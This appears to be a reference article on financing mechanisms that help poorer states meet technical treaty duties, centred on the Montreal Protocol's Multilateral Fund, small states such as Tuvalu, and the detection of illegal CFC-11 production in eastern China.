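# Financing mechanisms that let poorer states take part in technical treaty regimes

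## Why technical treaties need to pay some of their members

Many international treaties require their members to do technical work. A government that joins a climate agreement has to measure its country's greenhouse gas emissions. A government that renounces nuclear weapons has to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors check its records, and one that agrees to phase out a refrigerant has to be able to identify it when it arrives by ship. A technical treaty regime is a treaty whose members need technical skill, equipment or data to meet their duties, together with the treaty's institutions.

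Poorer states often cannot pay for the work that technical treaties require, so richer members pay for some of it. The main arrangements are the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer; technical cooperation at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology; and climate adaptation finance, which helps countries live with a changed climate. Smaller funds pay for laboratories, reports or plane tickets. Some of this funding has given countries people who can do the work, but some has achieved little beyond formal membership. An international agreement on AI safety would face the same problem if it relied on data, monitoring or inspections to verify that states were doing what they agreed to do.

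### What a government has to do

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much work a short legal duty can require. Its Article VII obliges every member to make it a crime for people or companies to produce or use chemical weapons, and to designate a National Authority, an office that deals with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's guide *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) describes these as only the baseline measures. Customs officers also have to control trade in listed chemicals, and private chemical firms have to accept monitoring of what they make and use.

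The office can be tiny. The OPCW tells new members that one or two people in an existing ministry are enough for a country with no chemical weapons and hardly any chemical industry. Ozone offices are similarly small. The one in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consists of an assistant and a director who also runs the government's sustainable development unit. According to *The Vienna Convention & The Montreal Protocol*, by the country's Ministry of Tourism, these two people handle the national compliance strategy, data, projects, legislation and liaison with other ministries.

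A single treaty therefore costs a member little, but small states join many of them. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 11,000 people, had an economy of about US$43 million in 2018. By 2019 it had ratified 19 environmental agreements, according to the *Tuvalu State of Environment Report 2022* from the Secretariat of the Pacific Regional Environment Programme (SPREP). One small department prepares the reports on biodiversity, mercury, ozone, persistent pollutants and desertification. Each has its own template, and some are due every year, others every two or four. The department submitted many on time. SPREP attributed the late ones to the number of agreements, the very small staff, the differing formats and staff turnover. One report on persistent pollutants, due in August 2018, had still not been submitted, although officials had finished the assessment behind it. A consulting company,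 Ecosure, wrote the SPREP report with the department's help.

Arms control treaties add further obligations. Tuvalu joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1979, the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and the nuclear test ban treaty in 2022, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1991, subjects it to the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Yet the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Tuvalu* shows that Tuvalu is not a member of the agency and belongs to none of the technical cooperation agreements on the agency's list. It therefore has safeguards duties but no vote in the agency and no technical aid from it.

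Tuvalu appears to have few officials to handle its treaties. In a January 2026 form, it notified the secretariat of the Minamata Convention (2026), the treaty on mercury, that its contact would be the biodiversity officer, who was also acting director of the environment department. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which serves the ozone treaties, lists the same official as a contact. InforMEA's *Contacts HUB*, the UN's directory of treaty officials, lists the sender of the form as Tuvalu's director of environment, but by January 2026 the sender was working in Samoa for SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment programme.

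### Three reasons to pay, and what each one buys

Richer members sometimes pay because poorer ones would otherwise stay out. Agenda 21, the plan that governments drew up for the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, offered development money to bring poor countries into environmental agreements. It estimated the cost at $561.5 billion a year, of which developed countries were to supply $141.9 billion, according to Environment magazine (2009).

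A government compares what a treaty will cost it with what it expects to gain, and a payment meant to win its participation has to cover the shortfall. The payment is usually based on incremental cost, which is what the treaty makes a country spend beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a factory owner was going to replace a production line for $1 million, and a line that avoids the banned chemical costs $1.3 million. The incremental cost is $300,000, which the fund pays, and the owner pays the rest. The $1 million is an estimate of what the owner would have spent without the treaty, and the recipient gains from estimating low. Spending to win participation therefore tends to consist of fairly large sums for machinery and compensation, paid to countries whose absence would harm the treaty.

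Nobody needed to buy Tuvalu's participation in this way, because the country used too little of the ozone-depleting chemicals to noticeably affect the ozone layer. Its plan for phasing them out, held by SPREP, started from a baseline of 0.328 tonnes a year (weighted by the harm each chemical does to the ozone layer), all of it imported. Even so, the ozone fund had approved US$1,101,929 for Tuvalu by the end of 2025. The fund must therefore have another reason to pay countries like Tuvalu, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat says it is to "enable their compliance".

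*On compliance*, by the American legal scholars Chayes and Chayes, makes the best-known case that states which break treaties have often not decided to cheat. The treaty text may be unclear, circumstances may have changed, or the government may lack the means. If that is right, help will do more good than punishment. This help pays for someone to draft the law, a salary for the officer who collects the figures, and training that must be repeated whenever staff leave, which is quite different from compensating a factory. Tuvalu's current ozone funding includes US$180,000 for "institutional strengthening", which in practice means keeping the office going. Under its ozone law, published on PacLII (an online library of Pacific legislation), environment officers, police and customs officers all enforce the import rules, so all three services need training.

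Critics of this view argue that states comply with most treaties because most treaties demand little. When a treaty requires a costly change, they say, a government has a motive to cheat that training does not remove. This argument is reasonable for large industrial producers but much weaker for the finished assessment that never left Tuvalu, since it is hard to see what anyone gained by holding it back. Even in poor countries, though, compliance depends on more than ability. Fairman and Ross, in *International Aid for the Environment*, reviewed fifty years of development aid and found that the recipient's own political commitment had a dramatic effect on whether aid worked. Paying an officer's salary does not ensure that the minister will read the officer's reports.

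Richer members also pay because verification breaks down if some members cannot do their part. Nuclear safeguards depend on each state keeping a record of its nuclear material, which inspectors then check. The IAEA has acknowledged that these national systems differ widely in effectiveness. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. Thirteen of them still had an old version of a protocol for states with little nuclear material, and the agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for those states. The old version suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify.

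Money alone would not fix this, because the government must first accept the newer text in an exchange of letters. It then owes a report, and somebody has to know how to write one. Making checks work requires spending on instruments and their calibration, laboratories, data links and a trained person to meet the inspectors. Most of the benefit goes to the other members, who learn something they could not otherwise know, so there is a good case for sharing the cost among all members. This argument has a limit that the compliance argument lacks. If the only aim is a reliable reading, foreign technicians can install and run the instrument, and the host country need not learn anything.

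### The choices every fund makes

Treaty members must decide whether contributions are compulsory. Assessed contributions are compulsory and divided among members by an agreed scale, while members can withhold voluntary contributions even where the fund publishes a target share for each country. The IAEA uses assessed contributions for its regular budget, including most of the cost of inspections, and relies on voluntary ones for technical cooperation. Newer treaties still face the choice. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the Treaty on the Prohibition* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how the treaty banning nuclear weapons could set up a voluntary fund. Voluntary contributions are easier to agree on, but they suit one-off purchases better than salaries, because salaries need reliable funding and pledges may not arrive.

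Treaty bodies and funds divide votes in different ways. Each member of the IAEA has one vote in the General Conference, and there were 180 members in September 2025, but much of the agency's business goes through a 35-member Board of Governors (IAEA 2025). Some funds give donors and recipients equal numbers of seats, and others weight votes by contribution. Donors are likely to pay less if they can always be outvoted, and recipients without a say are likely to get the projects donors prefer.

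The rules on eligible costs determine what capacity a fund can build. A fund that pays for equipment but not staff will leave a country with equipment but without the staff to use it. Covering only incremental cost works well for the factory owner above. But for a government that had no ozone office before the treaty, nearly every cost is incremental, so the argument shifts to whether salaries count and for how many years.

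Many funds give their money to an implementing agency, such as a UN agency or the World Bank, which carries out the projects. All of Tuvalu's current ozone projects, for example, run through the UN Environment Programme. Under the alternative, direct access, an accredited national institution receives the money without going through an international agency. This gives local staff practice in running projects, but getting accredited is itself a technical hurdle. Small islands often take a middle option and work through regional bodies. They rely on these bodies to make up for limited capacity, according to the UN Convention to Combat Desertification (UNCCD, 2026).

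Finally, a fund can pay in advance or pay for results. Payment for results is meant to prevent waste, but it also encourages some governments to choose easy targets. Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) studied World Bank lending for environmental management and separated targets of form, which are met when a law or agency exists, from targets of function, which are met when it has an effect. They argue that governments with weak institutions have little chance of meeting targets of function, so they choose the easier targets of form to keep receiving aid. The countries that most need working institutions then gain least from the scheme. A fund that pays for results therefore has to choose carefully which results it counts, and has to pay for some of the work before those results are achieved.

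### A working test

Technical capacity here means a state's ability to do a treaty's technical work with its own staff and institutions, to keep doing it after outside funding ends, and to meet a standard that inspectors, reviewers, other laboratories or other outside parties accept. Each fund can be assessed on these three criteria. Token participation is membership, attendance or reporting without that capacity. The standard example is a national report that a hired consultant writes and then takes home.

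The test is this reference's own, and it is stricter than the figures treaty bodies usually publish, which serve a different purpose. The OPCW reports that thousands of people have taken part in its meetings and courses since 1997, but this measures only attendance. Of the US$1.1 million approved for Tuvalu's ozone work, the fund had paid out US$723,439 by the end of 2024, but neither figure shows whether a customs officer in Funafuti, the capital, can identify a cylinder of banned gas. Membership counts are no better, as the 13 states with old nuclear protocols show. The test is closer to the approach of the National Humanities Center's *Institutions for Environmental Aid*, a collection that asks, among other things, whether aid institutions increase national capacity.

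Saint Vincent's ozone unit now tests every refrigerant that enters at the port and has encountered a few attempts at illegal imports, an official there says in UNIDO's *St Vincent and the Grenadines*. The answer to the first question is therefore clearly yes. But UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, helped to provide the equipment, so the second question stays open until a tester breaks and someone has to find the money to replace it. Tuvalu is harder to judge. The Government of Tuvalu's *Tuvalu’s GHG data repository tool* describes a national store of greenhouse gas data that the government developed with SPREP, with training for local staff. If those staff leave at the usual rate, the answer to the second question could change within a few years.

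The first question is harder to answer for regional bodies. When Tuvalu's former environment director moves to SPREP, the country loses an official but can still draw on that person's knowledge, because SPREP serves Tuvalu and its neighbours. For a state of 11,000 people, that may be the only realistic form of capacity, and it seems unfair to count it as a failure. It is still weaker than having the person in the national office, because SPREP's staff answer to many governments and outside donors pay for part of its work. The Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, financed the survey of Tuvalu, for example. A regional service therefore passes the test only if it would still exist, and still help Tuvalu, after that money stopped.

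## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, has 198 parties, and its Multilateral Fund supports the developing countries among them. By the end of 2025, the Fund's committee had approved US$4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87% of the projects were complete. These totals come from the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), in which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's expert advisory body, estimated the funding needed for the next three years.

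Much of the fund's money has gone to factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals or used them in their products. A much smaller amount has paid for government ozone offices like Tuvalu's.

### How China and India came in

The 1987 text bound developed countries first and gave developing countries a grace period, during which they could even increase their use of the controlled chemicals. These were then chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), found in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and halons, found in fire extinguishers. A developing country qualified for the grace period if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. Countries with this status are called Article 5 parties, after the article of the treaty that defines it.

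China and India wanted more than extra time to comply. Their large populations were starting to buy refrigerators, and both countries objected to paying Western companies for substitutes when the West had used most of the chemicals being replaced. They stayed out of the treaty, and growth in their markets could in time have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere.

The parties met in London in June 1990, tightened the controls and created a fund for developing countries' incremental costs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). China joined the protocol a year later and India in 1992. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that access to the money was a major reason for China's ratification.

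The bargain also explains why sources give two figures for the Fund's first budget, which covered 1991–1993. In London the parties set the budget at US$160 million, the figure the Multilateral Fund lists. They also allowed for up to US$80 million more if other developing countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel includes this addition and gives US$240 million.

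### What the Fund pays for

Article 10 of the treaty, which the London Amendment rewrote, requires the Fund to meet the agreed incremental costs of Article 5 parties so that they can comply. A country therefore cannot decide on its own which costs the Fund will pay. The parties adopted a list of eligible costs. For factories, it covers new or converted equipment, patents and royalties, staff training, adapting technology to local conditions and retiring machines early. For users of the chemicals, it covers replacing equipment, recycling, destruction and technical advice. Nearly all of the money is in grants.

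An invented example shows how the calculation works. A factory makes household refrigerators and uses 100,000 kilograms of a CFC each year to blow the insulating foam. A flammable substitute requires new foam machines, ventilation and fire protection, which cost US$1,000,000. For the limited period that the Fund covers, the new ingredients cost an extra US$300,000, and the firm saves US$100,000 that it would have spent on the CFC. A company from a developed country owns 15% of the factory, and the Fund does not pay that owner's share. The cost per kilogram is then:

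(1,000,000 + 300,000 − 100,000) × 0.85 ÷ 100,000 = US$10.20

In 1995 the Fund's committee set a limit for household refrigerators of US$13.76 per kilogram of ozone-depleting substances phased out. The hypothetical factory falls below this limit, so it can receive the full US$1,020,000, while the foreign owner pays the other US$180,000.

If the same factory used only 50,000 kilograms, the extra ingredient cost and the saving on the CFC would both halve, but the machines would cost the same, so the cost would rise to US$18.70 per kilogram. At the limit the grant would be US$688,000, and the firm would have to find the remaining US$247,000 or keep using the CFC. The rule funds the largest reductions first and puts small firms at a disadvantage. The committee has since allowed higher limits for small and medium-sized firms that are entirely locally owned. A firm also gains from overstating its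 use of the chemical, since every extra kilogram raises the permitted grant, so somebody has to check the purchase records.

A successful conversion usually needs no further subsidy, because the company has a working production line, staff who know how to run it, and a reason to maintain it, which is to sell refrigerators. This kind of capacity is the easiest to sustain after outside funding ends. But it belongs to the company and does little to help a government detect illegal imports.

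### Who decides, and when the money arrives

A fourteen-member Executive Committee approves the projects, with seven seats for developing countries (Article 5 parties) and seven for the other parties. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can pass a decision without the other group's support. In practice, the committee decides by consensus.

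Developing countries have equal seats but have not always had equal influence. ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) found that members from developing countries knew the financial information less well, and that new members struggled to learn the precedents that decide which projects are approved. It recommended a short primer for new members.

Contributions follow the United Nations scale, adjusted so that no country pays more than 22% of the total, and come close to being assessed contributions. By 2003 donors had paid over 92% of what they had agreed to pay for the years since 1991, though 20 of the 51 still owed money. A few governments had not paid because nobody had sent them a request.

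Four implementing agencies prepare and run most of the projects: the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Development Programme, UNIDO and the World Bank. UNEP charges a fee of 11–13% of a project's cost. The other three charge 6.5–9% and also share about US$6 million a year for their permanent staff. A government that wants a grant normally applies through one of the four or through a donor's own aid agency, so the Fund does not offer direct access.

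Most of the money now depends on national targets. A government and the committee first agree how much of a chemical the country uses, and all later reductions start from that amount. They then sign a multi-year agreement that limits consumption and schedules payments. The agencies report before each payment, and independent verifiers check the national plan. The committee requires the agencies to hold back 10% of the money for repairing and servicing cooling equipment until the plan's final year. Once a country has accepted funding to eliminate a chemical completely, it cannot claim again for the same tonnes. So far, 116 countries have accepted such funding for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced many CFCs.

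Tying payments to tonnes consumed avoids the easy targets for institutional form that Buntaine and colleagues found in World Bank lending, because a country's consumption has to fall whatever laws it passes. But the government supplies most of the figures, so a country can appear to comply with false import records.

### Ozone offices and their networks

The committee began paying for national ozone units in June 1992. These grants, which it calls institutional strengthening, total about US$210 million, or 5% of the Fund's approvals. About 146 countries have benefited, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. A recent decision raised the grants by 38%, set a minimum of US$60,000 a year and lengthened each renewal from two years to three. Longer renewals matter to small offices, which otherwise spend much of their time applying for money to pay their staff.

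The panel estimated that these grants would cost US$44.9 million for 2027–2029, or roughly US$100,000 per country per year on average. That will pay for one or two people and some equipment, and a government may still have to add its own money. Even so, the grants are a very cheap way to have an official in nearly every developing country who knows the treaty's rules and can answer the secretariat's questions.

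UNEP links these officials through its Compliance Assistance Programme, which began as an information service in 1991 and moved most of its work to five regional offices about a decade later. Each regional team helps governments with laws, data and training, and organises a network of ozone officers who meet periodically to compare how they deal with illegal trade, dumped second-hand equipment and flammable refrigerants. The fund's staff and the agencies also attend, so they hear about problems directly. The programme costs nearly US$13 million a year.

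The panel describes the networks as very cost-effective but does not compare countries that had one with countries that lacked one, and hardly any of the latter exist. Still, the reasoning is persuasive. A new officer in a two-person unit has no senior colleague at home to ask, but can use the network to ask one in a neighbouring country. This partly solves the problem of staff turnover, which delayed Tuvalu's reports.

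The ozone units meet two parts of the test for technical capacity, since national staff do the work and the treaty's bodies accept their data. Units that have run for thirty years on renewable grants are also far more than token participation. Nobody yet knows whether they would outlast the funding, because in most countries it has never stopped. Croatia and Romania no longer receive it, but both have joined the European Union, which has its own ozone laws, so neither case shows what would happen in a poorer country.

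### Countries that use very little

A country that uses a few tonnes of refrigerant a year has no factories to convert. It has to train repair technicians, control imports and write rules. The cost-per-kilogram formula would give it almost nothing, so the committee pays a lump sum that depends on how much the country's repair trade uses. ICF International's 2012 *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* found that these countries had received about 10% of the money while accounting for about 3% of developing countries' consumption.

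That amount is generous per tonne but very small per country. The current plans cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Parties added HFCs to the Protocol through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and most developing countries must cut them to 10% below an agreed baseline by 2029. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examined one country from each size group and separated the costs that every country bears, such as legislation, licensing systems and customs guidelines, from those that grow with the number of technicians.

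| Refrigerant used in repairs (tonnes a year) | Grant for first HFC plan (US$) | Fixed costs (US$) | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 135,000 | 47,500 | 35% |
| 15–40 | 145,000 | 58,500 | 40% |
| 80–120 | 170,000 | 94,935 | 56% |
| 160–200 | 190,000 | 116,400 | 61% |
| 300–360 | 360,000 | 120,100 | 33% |

The table has a single country in each group, so it can only suggest a pattern. Countries in the middle groups appear to spend more than half of their grant before they train anyone. Those in the smallest groups spend a lower share on fixed costs, but the panel judged their total too small to do either job properly. It warned of programmes that are "compliant in design but constrained in implementation depth", which fairly describes how token participation comes about without bad faith. In 2023 the panel had noted that the first payment to some small countries would be close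 to what the Fund had already spent on writing their plans.

Training presents the same difficulty. Twelve Pacific countries, including Tuvalu, share one plan worth US$1.63 million. It sets aside US$260,500 to train all 822 technicians in the twelve countries, about US$317 each. The panel's figures for the plans of the larger group of small consumers work out at under US$200 per technician. Training costs more in the Pacific because trainers and trainees have to travel between islands. However, the joint plan covers every technician, which few national plans do.

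### What the evaluators measured

Three outside assessments, the first two commissioned by the parties, cover the Fund's first three decades. For the 2004 study, ICF Consulting reviewed documents, interviewed officials and studied selected countries, then used its own judgement to grade 23 areas of the Fund's work from one to five. By then, nearly US$1.6 billion in contributions had supported about 4,600 projects in 134 countries and ozone offices in 131. The consultants expected the projects approved up to 2002 to eliminate about 127,890 tonnes of consumption and 52,260 tonnes of production, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. They judged the Fund very successful, but most of the 23 areas concerned management, such as how quickly agencies spent money or whether projects overlapped, and few concerned what recipients could do unaided.

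ICF International carried out the second study in 2011 and 2012. The firm interviewed officials from 16 developing countries, 9 donor countries and all four agencies, and analysed the Fund's project database. It credited the projects with eliminating 256,153 tonnes of consumption and 192,628 tonnes of production between 1993 and 2011. Completed projects slightly exceeded their targets and cost slightly less than planned, but took an average of 31 months instead of the planned 20. Every developing country that had reported its 2010 figures had met that year's ban on CFCs. ICF rated the ozone offices the most effective of the projects that did not involve factory investment.

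The compliance result is impressive, although it leaves out countries that had not yet reported. The rating of the offices deserves more caution because many of the people the consultants interviewed work with those offices or depend on their grants.

Donor governments commissioned the third assessment through MOPAN, a network of 19 countries that reviews the international organisations they finance. *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) draws on 64 documents, interviews with staff of the Fund and its agencies, and a survey of partners in 26 countries. The assessors praised the Fund's clear long-term targets, small expert staff and independent verification before each payment. They found that the Fund's own evaluations presented findings without explaining them, and that it monitored office grants and training less thoroughly than factory projects. They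 also found that project proposals did not explicitly analyse the recipients' capacity or the assumptions on which lasting results depended.

The evidence for the Fund's effects is strongest on the tonnes of ozone-depleting substances phased out and weakest on whether it built recipient countries' capacity. MOPAN's assessors considered the Fund's results sustainable until scientists detected unexplained emissions of CFC-11, which all countries were supposed to have phased out.

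Later compliance figures are also good. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Its briefing *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reported that almost all parties had met their first HFC limits, and that HFC production and consumption in developing countries had started to fall in 2023.

### Single factories or whole sectors

The best evidence that the Fund's rules made a difference comes from China, where the method of payment changed while the source of the money stayed the same. The Fund at first approved projects one factory at a time, and later paid for whole sectors under a common limit. Zhao found the sector-wide method far more effective because it closed major loopholes. Zhao also linked it to China's freeze on the use and production of CFCs by 1999 and of halons by 2002.

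Paying single factories to stop using CFCs may not reduce a country's total use. Suppose ten firms make foam and the Fund pays one of them to convert. The chemical is now slightly cheaper for the other nine, and one of them can expand to take the first firm's customers, or an eleventh firm may open. The project file still records a successful conversion. Under a sector agreement, the government commits to a limit on the sector's total use, so it has to control new firms as well, and the next payment depends on that total.

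Zhao drew three recommendations from this. Countries that cannot show they are complying should lose eligibility. The Fund should concentrate on sectors where manufacturers have little reason to change on their own. Governments should use market instruments, possibly including an auction in which firms bid the smallest grant they would accept. The Fund had already begun to move towards national agreements of this kind, which are now its normal practice.

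Part of the improvement came from timing, because the sector approach came later, when deadlines were closer and substitutes were probably cheaper. China also had a government that could enforce a limit on thousands of firms. A country without a working licensing system could not keep a sector agreement, so the ozone office has to come first.

### Was it the money?

Another explanation of why developing countries joined and complied gives the Fund a minor role. The treaty forbids its members to trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. For CFCs, the ban on imports from non-members began in 1990 and the ban on exports to them in 1993. A country that imported all its refrigerant would have lost its legal supply by staying out. Meanwhile, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and international companies were changing their products everywhere at once. On this view, developing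 countries would have joined and complied anyway, and the grants mainly made the process easier.

China and India both joined after the Fund was created but before the export ban, so the dates do not show whether the money or the threat of the ban persuaded them. Zhao's finding suggests that the money mattered more in China's case, which makes sense because a country that can produce its own CFCs has less to fear from losing imports.

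The Kigali Amendment offers a cleaner comparison. Its ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not start until 2033, yet 125 of the 144 Article 5 parties had ratified it by April 2026. Ratification makes a country eligible for HFC grants, and by the anniversary the committee had approved plans for 91 countries worth US$174.5 million. A trade ban that far off cannot be the main reason so many countries ratified early. In many cases the money cannot be either, because a grant of US$145,000 over several years is unlikely to persuade a government to ratify. The first limits were easy to meet, which must have helped, and by then each country also had an ozone unit whose staff knew the subject and could prepare the papers. If the ozone units mattered, the Fund's influence came more through these offices, which it had paid for since the 1990s, than through the new grants.

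Cheap substitutes are a stronger alternative explanation for compliance. The Fund subtracts a firm's savings from its grant, but no rule can show what the firm would have done without the grant. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reported that China and India were already producing much less HFC than their coming limits allow, and concluded that neither would need investment money for HFC production in 2027–2029. Their production is below the limits partly because each country's HFC baseline includes 65% of its old HCFC baseline, which leaves room for growth.

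Punishment has played almost no visible part in securing compliance with the Protocol. Since 1992 an Implementation Committee has examined suspected breaches and recommended ways to restore compliance. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties first suspended a member's right to trade in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs with other members. The threat of suspension may have influenced other members before then, but no one can measure that effect.

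Neither ICF evaluation had a comparison group, because almost every developing country received money. The most reasonable reading is that the trade rules gave small importers a good reason to join, while the Fund brought in China and paid for the officials who made compliance possible. The Fund's effect on what factories did probably varied with the price of the substitute.

### The 2026 replenishment

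The parties refill the Fund every three years. In November 2026 they agreed in Kigali on US$695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reported that US$360 million of this is new and US$335 million is carried over from earlier rounds.

| Period | New contributions (US$ million) | Carried over (US$ million) | Total including interest (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 34 | 540 |
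| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The 2024–2026 budget was the Fund's largest, but nearly half of it was carried over from earlier periods. New contributions for 2027–2029 are the smallest since the first round in 1991–1993, even before adjusting for inflation. Each country's share is capped at 22%, so none owes more than about US$79 million over the three years.

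In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated the need at US$1.28–1.76 billion. By November it had revised the range to US$1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed budget covers between 41% and 57% of the revised estimate.

The United States and Australia had already argued in July that the previous round far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates had produced a large surplus. The United States also objected that the panel calculated reductions from each country's permitted baseline instead of its actual use, and called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted estimates based on actual consumption and past spending. The panel answered that the parties had instructed it to use the baseline. It conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that all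 19 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029.

China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their technical and financial needs were growing and that the budget should match the panel's figures. Other recipients said the estimate was too low because it left out digital tools and the recovery of used refrigerant. Cuba cited the fixed costs of small countries. In Kigali, Rwanda's environment minister asked for a predictable sum because licensing, quotas and technician training depend on it.

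The donors' case rests on solid evidence, since the Fund is carrying over about a third of its last budget and some countries are already well below their limits. But some of the unspent money may still be needed, because projects have long run late and most HFC plans are only beginning. Much of the disagreement also concerns timing. The panel worked out two payment schedules for HFCs, and the faster one costs about US$270 million more in 2027–2029 only because it brings work forward from later years.

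The smaller budget will probably delay HFC projects most. By the panel's lowest estimates from May, HCFC work would cost US$451 million, and the offices, networks, agencies and committee another US$129 million. That would leave US$115 million for HFCs, against an estimated need of at least US$702 million. If the donors are right that the estimates are inflated, the HCFC work will cost less and the gap will be smaller. Most developing countries must cut their HFCs to 10% below the baseline by January 2029, and their figures for that year will be the first good evidence of whether the donors were right.

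## Illegal CFC-11 production and the gaps in ozone monitoring

According to the national figures the Multilateral Fund relies on, the phase-out of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, was a complete success. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, four years before the ban on CFCs took effect in developing countries. But in May 2018, scientists reported that someone was probably still making CFC-11.

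### The slowdown in the decline

Sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks down about one fifty-second of the CFC-11 in the air each year. The total shrinks more slowly than that because old foam and refrigerators leak. Scientists can work out emissions without relying on government reports by subtracting the measured decline from the amount sunlight destroys. In round numbers close to the real ones, an atmosphere holding 5.2 million tonnes loses 100,000 tonnes to sunlight in a year. If the total fell by only 45,000 tonnes, then 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air. If the total is falling by only 30,000 tonnes a year a few years later, emissions have risen to about 70,000 tonnes a year.

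Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues estimated CFC-11 emissions using air samples from remote sites such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, after which the decline slowed by about half. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or 25%. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for no more than half of that rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the new source had to be in the north. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain such a sudden rise, and Montzka's team concluded that new, unreported production was the likely cause.

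### Tracing the source to eastern China

Remote stations measure the world total well because no single factory affects them much, but for the same reason they cannot locate a factory. Locating one requires a station downwind of it. Two islands had such a station, Jeju in South Korea (the Gosan station) and Hateruma in southern Japan. The instruments there measure the air every hour or two. Wind from the open ocean gives a steady low reading, called the baseline, and wind that has crossed an industrial region gives a higher one.

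Scientists use weather records to find out which region raised the reading. A computer model releases thousands of simulated particles at the station and traces them backwards through several days of recorded winds to show where the air touched the ground. From this, scientists calculate how much each region's emissions would add to each reading.

A simplified example has two regions, A and B. On Monday the wind crosses only A, and according to the model, every 1,000 tonnes A emits in a year adds 2 units to the reading. The reading is 10 units above the baseline, so A emits 5,000 tonnes a year. On Tuesday the wind crosses both regions, and 1,000 tonnes adds 1 unit if it comes from A and 3 if it comes from B. The reading is 11 units above the baseline. A's emissions account for 5 of those units, so B's account for the other 6, which means B emits 2,000 tonnes a year. Real studies solve such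 equations for many regions and thousands of readings at once. The readings and wind data are inexact, so the result is a range, and researchers run several models to see how much it depends on the model.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase explained at least 40–60% of the global rise in emissions. The researchers could not locate the rest because many of the other possible sources had no suitable monitoring station close enough.

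### What China and the Fund did

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already sent investigators to Chinese foam makers. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. The treaty was by then restricting HCFCs too, which probably gave firms a reason to violate the earlier phase-out of CFCs.

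China's government inspected more than a thousand firms, reported finding CFC-11 at only a few and seized about 30 tonnes, far less than the thousands of tonnes a year implied by the stations' measurements. It nevertheless promised new testing laboratories, tighter control of the raw materials and its own network for monitoring these gases in the air. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the manager of an insulation company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11.

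The Fund's committee still had some influence, because China was receiving grants to phase out HCFCs. The committee asked China to report on its enforcement and invited the country to commission an independent study of what had made illegal production possible. The parties asked for a review of how the treaty and the Fund checked compliance, but they never formally found China in breach.

Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, from 2018 to 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level. Using data from the two island stations, Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes less than its annual emissions in 2014–2017.

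Publicity and enforcement probably explain much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but not all of it. Park's team also tracked carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and found that its emissions began to fall one or two years earlier. Some of the illegal producers may therefore have stopped before the scientists published anything. Much of the CFC-11 they made is still in the walls of buildings and will leak out over decades.

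### Why the Fund's checks missed it

The Fund had approved US$150 million to close China's CFC factories, and further money for its foam makers. The licensed factories closed, but the Fund's independent checks were a condition of payment and ended when the payments did. After that, nobody from outside looked for unlicensed workshops. China's government may not have known about production there, so its report of zero may have been an honest mistake.

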